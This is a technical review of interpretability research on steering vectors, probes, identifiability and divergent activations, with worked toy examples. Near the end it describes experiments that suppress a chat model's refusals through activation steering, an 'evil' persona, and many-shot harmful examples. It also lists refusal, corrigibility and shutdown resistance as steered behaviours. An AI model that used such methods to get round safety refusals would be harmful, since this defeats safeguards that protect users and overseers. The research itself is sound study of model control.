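Adding a vector that detects a concept can reliably suppress that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Their experiments covered three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

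For each head, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector, and they kept the heads that detected the concept well. They then added each of these heads' vectors at more than 40 strengths, positive and negative, and dropped the strengths that spoiled the model's answers. In Qwen, one vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model favour such answers less. The researchers found clear examples of this inversion for all 15 combinations of model and concept, and it generally held up on new questions.

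The correlated coordinates in the toy example can't explain this, because they make the detector differ from the difference in means, and these vectors are differences in means. A thermostat is a better comparison. Its sensor accurately detects whether the room is warm, but warming the sensor by hand turns the heating off and makes the room colder. Some attention heads might similarly feed into later steps that suppress a tendency. This is only a guess, and Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism.

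Inverted vectors could often be identified before the model wrote anything. Adding one lowered the readings of later heads that also detect the concept, whereas adding an ordinary steering vector raised them. Sorting 90 selected vectors into inverted and ordinary ones by whether these readings fell or rose was 82 per cent accurate.

The researchers picked the clearest examples, so the 45 inverted vectors among those 90 don't show how common the effect is. A second set of experiments gives better evidence. Inference-time intervention, a well-known steering method, picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the detecting direction. When Torop and colleagues reversed the push for heads whose later readings fell, the results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. Inverted heads therefore seem common enough among good detectors to weaken the method.

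A probe direction with an inverted effect is a more serious problem than one with a small cosine. A vector with no effect wastes effort, but an inverted honesty vector would make the model less honest while the probe's score at the steered head went up, because adding a probe's own direction always raises its score.

### Dual steering

If a probe's direction is the wrong one to add to an activation, it may be possible to convert it into the right one. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for the last step of a model, where the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities for the next token.

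They start from the difference between probes and displacements, which they call a type mismatch. One can add a probe to an activation because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but that doesn't make the addition sensible. Similarly, a price list and a shopping basket each have one number per product. Multiplying each price by its quantity and adding up the results gives the bill, but adding the prices to the quantities would add the most units of the most expensive products.

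A probe can, however, be added to a different description of the same state. Let λ now stand for the final activation, and let γ(y) be the stored vector for token y. The dual coordinates of λ are the average token vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y), summed over all tokens y

A probe for "queen" against "king" is γ("queen") − γ("king"), a difference between token vectors, so it is the right kind of object to add to an average of token vectors. With β for the probe, *dual steering* looks for the activation λ′ with

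φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ

where t sets the strength. Ordinary steering with a probe uses λ′ = λ + tβ instead.

The main theorem shows what this achieves. Suppose we want the probe's score to reach some value c. Many activations have that score, and we would like the one that changes the model's predictions least. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for a softmax the gradient of D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) with respect to λ′ is

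φ(λ′) − φ(λ)

This gradient must be a multiple of β at the activation that minimises the divergence subject to β·λ′ = c. This is the condition for dual steering. Ordinary addition minimises straight-line distance under the same constraint, but a short distance can still mean a large change in the output.

A three-word vocabulary is enough to show the difference. "Father" has the vector (0, 0), "mother" has (2, 0) and "friend" has (3, 1). At the starting activation, (0, 0), each word has a probability of one third. The probe for "mother" against "father" is (2, 0). We want to make "mother" nine times as likely as "father" while keeping the probability of "friend" at one third.

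| Method | Activation reached | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | (1.10, 0) | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| Dual steering | (1.10, −1.69) | 7% | 60% | 33% |

Both activations have the same probe score and odds of nine to one. But adding the probe directly makes "friend" the most likely word, because the vector for "friend" happens to lie even further along the probe than the vector for "mother". Dual steering moves probability only from "father" to "mother". It changes the dual coordinates from (1.67, 0.33) to (2.20, 0.33), parallel to the probe.

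For a real vocabulary, Park and colleagues approximate the path in small steps. Each step solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current probabilities, Δλ is the change in the activation and ε is small. The causal inner product used a similar matrix but gave every word in the vocabulary equal weight. Here the weights change as the activation moves, so the path can curve. When the model is nearly certain of a few words, the matrix is close to having no inverse, and the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

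The theorem as told so far limits the change to all predictions together. To conclude that dual steering protects the *other* concepts, Park and colleagues need the concept to factorise. That means that words come in pairs such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", that every pair has the same odds of male to female, and that all remaining words are neutral. The total divergence then splits into two parts:

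D(total) = m · D(concept) + D(everything else)

where m is the original probability of all the paired words together. If the probe's score fully determines the odds of male to female, the first part is the same for every activation with score c. Minimising the total must then minimise the second part.

Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. For example, after "The nurse phoned her", the odds of male to female may differ between parents and colleagues. Park and colleagues call the requirement on the probe stringent, since nobody can guarantee that a probe trained on a limited set of texts gives the right odds everywhere. Dual steering can still help when the conditions don't hold, but the guarantee no longer applies.

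In tests on Gemma 3 4B and on a model that matches images with captions, dual steering changed the target concept with less effect on unrelated outputs than adding the probe directly. In one test, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next verb to its third-person form. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while adding the probe directly also moved a good deal of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Direct addition worked better with a difference between average activations, as one might expect, because that difference is already a displacement. For several concepts, adding this difference kept the probability of unrelated words fairly steady, although their ranking could still shift.

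Dual steering is the clearest explanation so far of how a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can be related but different. Like the earlier theorems about word pairs, it covers only representations that feed directly into a softmax. No equivalent formula exists yet for the middle layers, where most steering happens. Its guarantee also doesn't extend to honesty, because honesty has no pairs of words like "father" and "mother".

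## Whether one direction can be singled out as the concept

The probe directions and steering vectors that Pan and colleagues compared were nearly perpendicular, yet both pushed a model towards a value about equally well, so it is hard to say that either *is* the concept. A direction is *identifiable* if the evidence leaves only one candidate, apart from harmless differences stated in advance. For a steering vector, differences in length usually count as harmless, because doubling the vector's length and halving the steering strength changes nothing. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, warn that a method without identifiability can blend several concepts into one direction, or find different directions each time someone trains it.

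### Vectors that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the effects of steering can never single out one vector. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the model's output scores change as each coordinate of the activation changes. For a small push,

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

Suppose that some nonzero vector v₀ is in the *null space* of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0 and v₀ has no effect on the output. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. The same is true of adding any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

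In a model with three coordinates and one output score, where J = (1, 1, 0), the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5) both raise the score by 2. The angle between them is about 75 degrees, but J sends their difference, (1, −1, 5), to zero. Vectors with the same effect and length can even point in largely opposite directions, as do (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5), whose cosine similarity is −0.72.

A researcher could still recover J from the effects, since adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in turn would change the score by 1, 1 and 0. In this example, then, we can learn from behaviour how the score depends on the activation, but not which of the many suitable displacements to name after the concept.

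This is harmless for someone who only wants to raise the score, but not for someone who also uses the steering vector as a detector. Two vectors that steer identically can give opposite results when used to detect the concept. For an activation of (0, 0, 3), the dot product is 0 with (1, 1, 0) and 15 with (2, 0, 5).

### One null space for every prompt

The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the later layers' output for one prompt may have an effect for another. If a second prompt has J = (0, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 0) raises the score by 1 and (2, 0, 5) raises it by 5, so the two vectors are no longer equivalent. Only multiples of (1, −1, 1) leave the score unchanged on both prompts. A third prompt with J = (0, 0, 1) rules out all nonzero multiples, so any two different vectors have different effects on at least one of the three prompts.

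Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that the argument works only if all prompts share a null space. They assume that they do, on the grounds that different prompts probe the same few output dimensions. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because a model has many more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so J has more rows than columns and may have no null space. Many models do have a null direction, because the rescaling step before the final scores removes the overall length of the last activation, so lengthening that activation doesn't change the scores. But this null direction is the activation itself, which is different for every prompt.

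Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements don't fill the gap. They collected activations on 200 prompts and found that the activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. If they took one activation per prompt, the activations could not have varied in more than 199 dimensions in any model. More importantly, later layers don't necessarily ignore a direction in which activations don't vary. In the toy network with the false carry, one coordinate was zero for every ordinary sum, yet later layers added ten times its value to the answer. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

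Estimates based on the Jacobian itself differ widely, but they may not conflict. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that only about seven of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 input directions survive through the whole model. This figure is an effective rank, which gives little weight to weak directions, so those directions may still have some effect. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) pool the Jacobian over many texts and estimate that about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions matter at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They point out that the pooled figure can exceed the figure for any single prompt, as it did for the three toy prompts. Their estimate is also very rough, with an interval from 545 to 5,130, the upper end of which exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer.

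It seems likely that a few directions at a given layer have strong effects and many have weak ones. That supports a looser version of the argument, in which many vectors have *nearly* the same effect if they differ only along the weak directions and not by too much, but it doesn't show that infinitely many have exactly the same effect. The formula for the output holds only for small changes to the activations, so even a true null vector might affect the output if it were multiplied by a thousand.

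### How much the experiments prove

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim directly. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they computed a steering vector as the difference in means over 50 contrast pairs at the middle layer of each model. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector and compared the results on 100 new prompts. Classifiers scored the text for each trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and counted anything under 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over the traits, d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

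The significance of this result depends on the length of the steering vector, which the paper doesn't give. If the length was 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turned the steering vector by less than 6 degrees, which is too little to expect a difference.

The paper does report one test with a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, but the result is evidence against the claim. Adding this vector moved the model's output scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering had, depending on the model and trait. A vector from the null space would not have moved them at all.

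Venkatesh and Kurapath find reassurance in a different comparison. The outputs under v and v + v⊥, where v⊥ is the perpendicular vector, were 27 to 53 per cent closer together than the outputs under v and a random vector of the same length. But switching from v to a random vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are unrelated, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between the outputs. For formality in Llama, steering moved the scores by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64, so the theorem predicts a distance of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, close to the reported 137. The perpendicular vector's effect looks small in this comparison only because the distance for the random vector also includes the loss of v's effect.

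The trait scores may still have been similar, since the output can change in many ways without affecting politeness. But a small d doesn't prove equivalence. With 100 independently sampled outputs per condition, two identical vectors would show an average difference of about 0.11 by chance, and a single comparison has a margin of error of nearly 0.3. Any difference in the experiment was indistinguishable from noise, but a moderate one could have been missed. In a separate test across kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, which is possible, but noisy classifiers also make it harder to establish that two vectors are equivalent.

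The cosine similarity between the difference-in-means vector and the first principal component of the activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet |d| never exceeded 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions but gave similar scores.

That could happen with vectors like (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5). It would also happen if neither vector had much effect. To rule this out, the paper would have to show that each vector works better than no steering, but it doesn't do so for the principal component. A principal component also has no natural sign, so unless someone chooses it, the vector may point towards negative sentiment. For the difference in means, the paper plots results from zero steering strength upwards but gives no effect size to compare with the 0.12. If steering changed politeness by only 0.15, a difference of 0.12 would be most of the effect.

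Other work supports the conclusion more firmly than these experiments do. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from judgments of whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected. They then used gradients to find the part of each vector that affected the choice between answer letters, which lay in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions. This part had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the measured effect, even though its cosine with the full vector was only about 0.39, an angle of 67 degrees. The discarded part may have affected other things, but it was largely unnecessary for this effect.

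### Specific without being unique

If so many vectors work, one might suspect that any sufficiently large disturbance would. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down. He fixed the layer and strength of 109 interventions in advance, then measured how much each one raised the probability of the intended answer on new two-choice questions. The learned vectors, all differences in means, raised it by 0.124 on average. He compared them with three kinds of control:

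- *Norm-matched* vectors point in random directions and have the same length as the learned vector.
- *Label-shuffled* vectors come from the same contrast pairs, but with "positive" and "negative" swapped at random in about half of them.
- *Disruption-matched* vectors point in random directions, with a strength that changes next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector does.

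All three kinds of control vector had average effects close to zero. These averages are weak evidence by themselves, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its effects should roughly cancel out. Raj also made a fairer comparison with the strongest controls, drawing 20 of each kind per intervention and checking whether the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile, which with so few draws means roughly the top one or two. It did so in about 96 per cent of cases against norm-matched vectors, 84 per cent against disruption-matched vectors and 72.5 per cent against label-shuffled ones. The effect clearly depends on direction and not just on the size of the disturbance. Raj adds that this does not make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

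A learned vector can outperform random directions even when other directions also work, because random sampling almost never finds those alternatives. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 with the learned vector is about 19 times larger than a random direction typically has. Infinitely many vectors are that close, but a researcher would almost never draw one at random. Comparing the learned vector with random directions can therefore show that it is better than a typical vector, but not that it is better than these rare alternatives.

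In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 960 other directions, including random and label-shuffled ones. They adjusted the strength of each so that all disturbed predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The table groups these directions by their cosine similarity to the learned vector.

| Cosine with the learned vector | Effect, as a share of the learned vector's |
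|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector more than 70 degrees from the learned one (a cosine of 0.30) had almost three quarters of its effect. Some of that effect seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction, which made it score as somewhat less sycophantic, because perpendicular vectors averaged 29 per cent when they should have averaged zero. With that share removed, the vector still had about 60 per cent of the remaining effect. The vectors were compared at equal disturbance to the model, not equal length, so one that disturbs the model less can be applied at greater strength. The figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups mix different kinds of direction. Still, the curve is flattest near the learned vector, where it would have to be steep for the effect to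 single that vector out.

Luo and colleagues also explain why label-shuffled vectors are a strong baseline. Suppose that every contrast pair gives the same difference, (2, 0). Swapping the labels turns some of these into (−2, 0), so the average is shorter but lies on the same line. Unless the swaps cancel out, rescaling the average to its original length gives either the original vector or its opposite. The more consistent the differences are across pairs, the less of the concept's direction shuffling removes. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the part along the original direction and the total length shrink at the same rate. In their experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the learned one. Only four of 320 had a larger effect than the learned vector, all with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Because those four were so similar to the learned vector, their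 larger effects are poor evidence that it lacks a specific effect.

### Narrowing the choice

Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs, even though the researcher can also see the activations. A difference in means uses that extra evidence. If formal and informal texts produce activations that differ by (1, 1, 0) on average, then (1, 1, 0) is the displacement found in those texts, and (2, 0, 5) is not, even if steering with either vector produces the same outputs.

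A researcher could extend this check across several layers by adding a vector at layer 16 and testing whether the resulting change at layer 20 resembles the natural difference between formal and informal texts at that layer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the unused 5 in (2, 0, 5) will usually still be there some layers later. Two vectors that lead to the same output could produce very different activations in the layers before it.

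The natural difference is limited by the texts used to compute it. In the bank's data, candour and the mention of a charge always changed together, so the average difference combines the two. More answers of the same kind would make the estimate of that combination more precise but would not separate candour from the mention of a charge.

*Sparsity* can separate concepts if the texts vary enough. Joshi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. They train an autoencoder to rebuild the difference between the two activations in each pair from as few directions as possible. For example, some pairs might differ only in sex, some only in language, and some in both, by varying amounts. Training favors separate directions for sex and language because they rebuild these differences with fewer directions on average. The directions "female and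 French" and "female and English" could also rebuild every difference, but both would be needed even for a pair that differs only in sex.

They prove that this recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, under several assumptions. Activations must be linear in the concepts, and there can't be more varying concepts than dimensions. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others, a condition that the bank's data would fail. The amounts of change must also vary continuously, because otherwise different sets of directions can be equally sparse and can't be told apart by sparsity alone. For example, going from "king" to each of "queen", "roi" and "reine" takes one, one and two steps with the directions "female" and "French", and two, one and one with "French" and "female and French", for a total of four either way.

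In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the method did best on a set of single words, where the concepts were simple but correlated. The correlation between its learned dimensions and the concept labels was 0.90, against 0.58 for a standard sparse autoencoder. The figures were 0.62 and 0.61 on refusal, and 0.76 and 0.74 on TruthfulQA. So the guarantee gave little advantage on the concepts people most want to identify, perhaps because real data about them violates the guarantee's assumptions.

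*Varied environments* work by a similar logic. If a direction reflects the topic of the texts and not the concept, it should also vary among texts about other concepts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore look for directions in which activations for the target concept spread out more than those for other concepts. With S for a class's average squared spread around a common centre, they compute

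S(target) − r × average of S(other classes)

where r sets how heavily the other classes count. They keep the subspace spanned by this matrix's leading eigenvectors, and project the ordinary steering vector onto it.

A test of the method used ten concepts and drew about 90 per cent of the training examples from a single topic. The ordinary vector then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent. After projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by only 12 per cent, although the method was not given the topic. This is good evidence that comparison with other concepts removes some of what doesn't belong to the target concept. It can't remove something that accompanies only the target, as the mention of a charge accompanied candour.

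### Subspaces and classes of equivalent vectors

One response is to treat a concept as a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction, like the subspace of up to 256 dimensions that Geiger and colleagues found for entailment in BERT. This suits concepts that vary in more than one way, and it removes the need to choose among directions inside the subspace. But adding a dimension that the model ignores doesn't change any output, so the subspace isn't unique either. Xenos and colleagues use a subspace only as a filter, and their method still produces a single vector. Their subspace depends on r, on the number of dimensions kept and on which other concepts are in the comparison.

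The other response is to accept the ambiguity and define the concept as the whole class of vectors with the same effect. With J = (1, 1, 0), the vectors that raise the score by 2 form a plane containing (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5). If one needs a representative, the shortest member is an obvious choice. Here that is (1, 1, 0), which one can get from any other member by removing the part perpendicular to J.

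*Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies a related projection to activations before training a sparse autoencoder on them. It keeps the "live space" of a Jacobian averaged over contexts, so that the autoencoder concentrates on what affects the output. However, averaging can cancel effects of opposite sign. A direction that raises a word's score on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half would seem to have no effect, even though it affects the output on every prompt. "Shortest" also depends on how one measures length, and Yao and colleagues say that a claim about directions has to make this choice explicit.

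If many vectors can steer the same concept, the cosine between the steering vectors for two concepts can depend on which vectors were chosen. A high cosine is then not good evidence that the model treats the concepts as related, although researchers often use it that way. Raj steered one behaviour, measured the effect on another, and compared that effect with the cosine between their vectors. Over 1,176 comparisons, the cosine correlated only weakly with the effect (0.29), and its absolute value had almost no correlation with the size of the effect (0.04).

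A claim about the class can still be precise, but it has to state which outputs are compared, on which prompts and at what strengths, because these choices determine which vectors are equivalent. For example, researchers could claim that adding any vector in the class makes answers to a given set of questions more candid, and report how much everything else they measured changed. This is weaker than claiming that one vector is candour, but they can test it without first deciding which vector in the class is the real one.

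## Whether altered activations still mean what natural ones mean

Researchers learn what a direction means from natural activations. When they steer with that direction, the later layers receive an activation that the model may never produce by itself. Those layers were trained only on natural activations, so their response to other activations is untested. A direction that represents formality in natural activations could have a quite different effect outside them.

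### Swapping coordinates in a disc

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an altered activation *divergent* if it falls outside the natural ones. They show with a simple example how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. An interchange intervention that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

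√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 41 per cent too far out.

They also prove that, in general, swaps are safe for every pair of points only if the set already contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, because swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Rotating the axes first, as distributed alignment search does, can align a tilted box with them, but it doesn't help with a disc, which has the same shape after any rotation.

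The theorem guarantees only that some swaps leave the set. If the points are spread evenly over the disc, fewer than one in ten random swaps do. Grant and colleagues therefore also tested three methods in real models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, they added differences in means to activations and, separately, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they swapped subspaces found by distributed alignment search. They compared altered and natural activations by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

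So divergence is common, even for a reconstruction that isn't meant to change anything. But the measurement doesn't show whether later layers treat the altered activations differently, and Grant and colleagues don't think it invalidates the three methods.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

With F again as the rest of the model, a change v is *harmless* to a claim about F as a whole if

F(h + v) = F(h)

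for every natural activation h under study. This is the null space again, now as a reason not to worry. The same change can still mislead someone about a single layer inside F, since that layer may respond to v even if a later one cancels the response.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural activations leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that nobody tested. Their example is a small network that reads an activation (a, b, c, d) with three units:

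unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference in means (A minus B) is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
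| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The network classifies the first steered activation as A only because of unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. So although steering always produces the intended output, its success here is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

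Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if one moves the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of class A, and the network puts even that average in class B. An average of natural activations need not behave like any of them, as with the centre of the circle of weekdays.

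The same steered activation can also behave like a natural one in some contexts but not in others. In an extended version of the network, class C wins if unit 3 plus a number supplied by the context is large enough. The network classifies the steered activation as A when that number is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. It classifies natural activations as C only when the number is above 1.25. Tests that used only numbers below 0.75 would miss this difference, and nobody can test every context in a real model.

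### The dormant-subspace illusion

Researchers had been arguing about a case of this kind since 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange intervention can seem to find a variable in a place where the model doesn't keep it. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

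The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, which means that it would affect the output if it varied, but it never does.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second swap also gives the correct output, even though its direction plays no part in the ordinary computation. The first unit supplies the information about x and the second changes the output, much as two unrelated directions combined to produce the false carry in Llama.

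Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The next word in their sentences should be the name that appears only once, as in the example about Juana and Kristi. The model avoids the repeated name by tracking whether that name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this position in two places: the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100 per cent, the model favours the wrong name on average.

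| What they swapped | MLP units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights multiply to zero. For the residual stream direction, it is the part ignored by three attention heads known to matter for this task. If the rest of the direction causes the effect, removing the ignored part should make little difference, but in the MLP this eliminated most of the effect. Swapping all the MLP's units should change the variable if the MLP holds it, but the swap made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

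In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion. Their best argument uses the same toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as the genuine one, also has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). If we remove that part, the swap keeps only 20 per cent of its effect and the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction also fails the removal test. They argue that overlap with directions that don't affect the output is normal, because natural activations vary in many ways that later weights don't use.

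They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own run, a direction in the residual stream changed it in about 70 per cent. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

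Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded the point about the toy network, noting that rotating its hidden units swaps the false direction and the genuine one, so the distinction there is artificial. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also defended the 46.7 per cent figure, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with an effect that large would together change the model's answer.

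The two sides now disagree mostly about terminology. Both accept that GPT-2 carries the position of the name in the residual stream and that this MLP contributes little. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on divergence, which defines any movement along a dormant direction as divergence.

Both swaps in the toy network produce activations that never occur naturally, so divergence alone doesn't distinguish them. Every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), which rules out both (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1). The network outputs 5 for both, as it does for (5, 0, 5). Neither swap undermines the claim that the network will output 5, but only (3, 2, 1) misleads someone who wants to know which units normally carry x. The removal test can give false alarms, as the reply showed, so swapping the whole component is a safer way to check whether a layer holds a variable.

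### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

Distributed alignment search judges a swap only by the output, so it has no reason to avoid dormant directions. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence. In the network that adds three digits, a swap meant to produce S = 9 and z = 3 has natural counterparts, such as the activations for (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). With h* for the average of these counterparts and ĥ for the swapped activation, the penalty is

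½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

and training minimises it together with the usual loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version that looks only at the relevant dimensions cut the earth mover's distance along them from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and in a harder test the resulting maps worked better on classes left out of training.

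This remedy is partial, as Grant and colleagues say. It reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway. Its target is an average, which can be a poor guide, as in the network with classes A and B. The method also requires knowing which natural activations are the counterparts of the altered ones. Nobody knows this for "candour", although steering along a manifold has a similar aim and doesn't need a written algorithm.

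### Steered activations that match no prompt

The theorem of Mishra and colleagues, that steering almost surely misses every natural activation, implies that no prompt could have put the model in the steered state. To prove it, they take a prompt s that someone steers and any other prompt s′, and consider the squared distance between the steered activation on s and the natural activation on s′, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

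g(Θ) = ‖natural(s′, Θ) − steered(s, Θ)‖²

If the model uses smooth activation functions, g is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which g isn't zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. Earlier work indicates that ordinary training preserves this kind of result.

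The proof covers much more than steering, since almost any change to an activation, however small, would make it differ from every natural one. Even activations from ordinary use can fail a test that requires an exact match, because running several prompts in one batch shifts their activations slightly. Mishra and colleagues therefore had to accept near matches when they recovered prompts from natural activations.

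Their experiments also measured how far steered activations are from natural ones. They used three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and two kinds of steering, one that suppressed refusal and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. To recover a prompt from its activations, they tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position. This recovered the original prompt from natural activations every time. With steered activations it failed at the first token, because even the closest candidate's activation was far from the steered one.

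When they took the closest token anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering, and running the model on the recovered prompt gave ordinary, unsteered answers. So steering had moved the activations far from the original prompt's without bringing them close to any other prompt's. This is good evidence that steering doesn't imitate a different prompt of the same length, but it doesn't cover longer prompts. The failure at the first token was also to be expected, because the natural activation there depends only on that token, so there are few candidates to match.

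In a second experiment with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations got further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. They conclude that examples and steering reach a similar result through different internal processes. This conflicts with the view in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) that both change the strength of a model's belief in a concept.

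Both views can be right. Dozens of extra examples change an activation in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal, and the total distance includes all of them. In another test, a model copied a steered answer word for word, and its activations still didn't match the steered ones. To show that the mechanisms differ, researchers would have to compare the parts of the activations that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses.

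### Distance and use

Whether an altered activation keeps its natural meaning depends on how far it moves and whether later layers use it as they would use a natural one. The steering vectors that Shih and colleagues studied were far longer than the natural change, and two further experiments suggest that such vectors also work differently.

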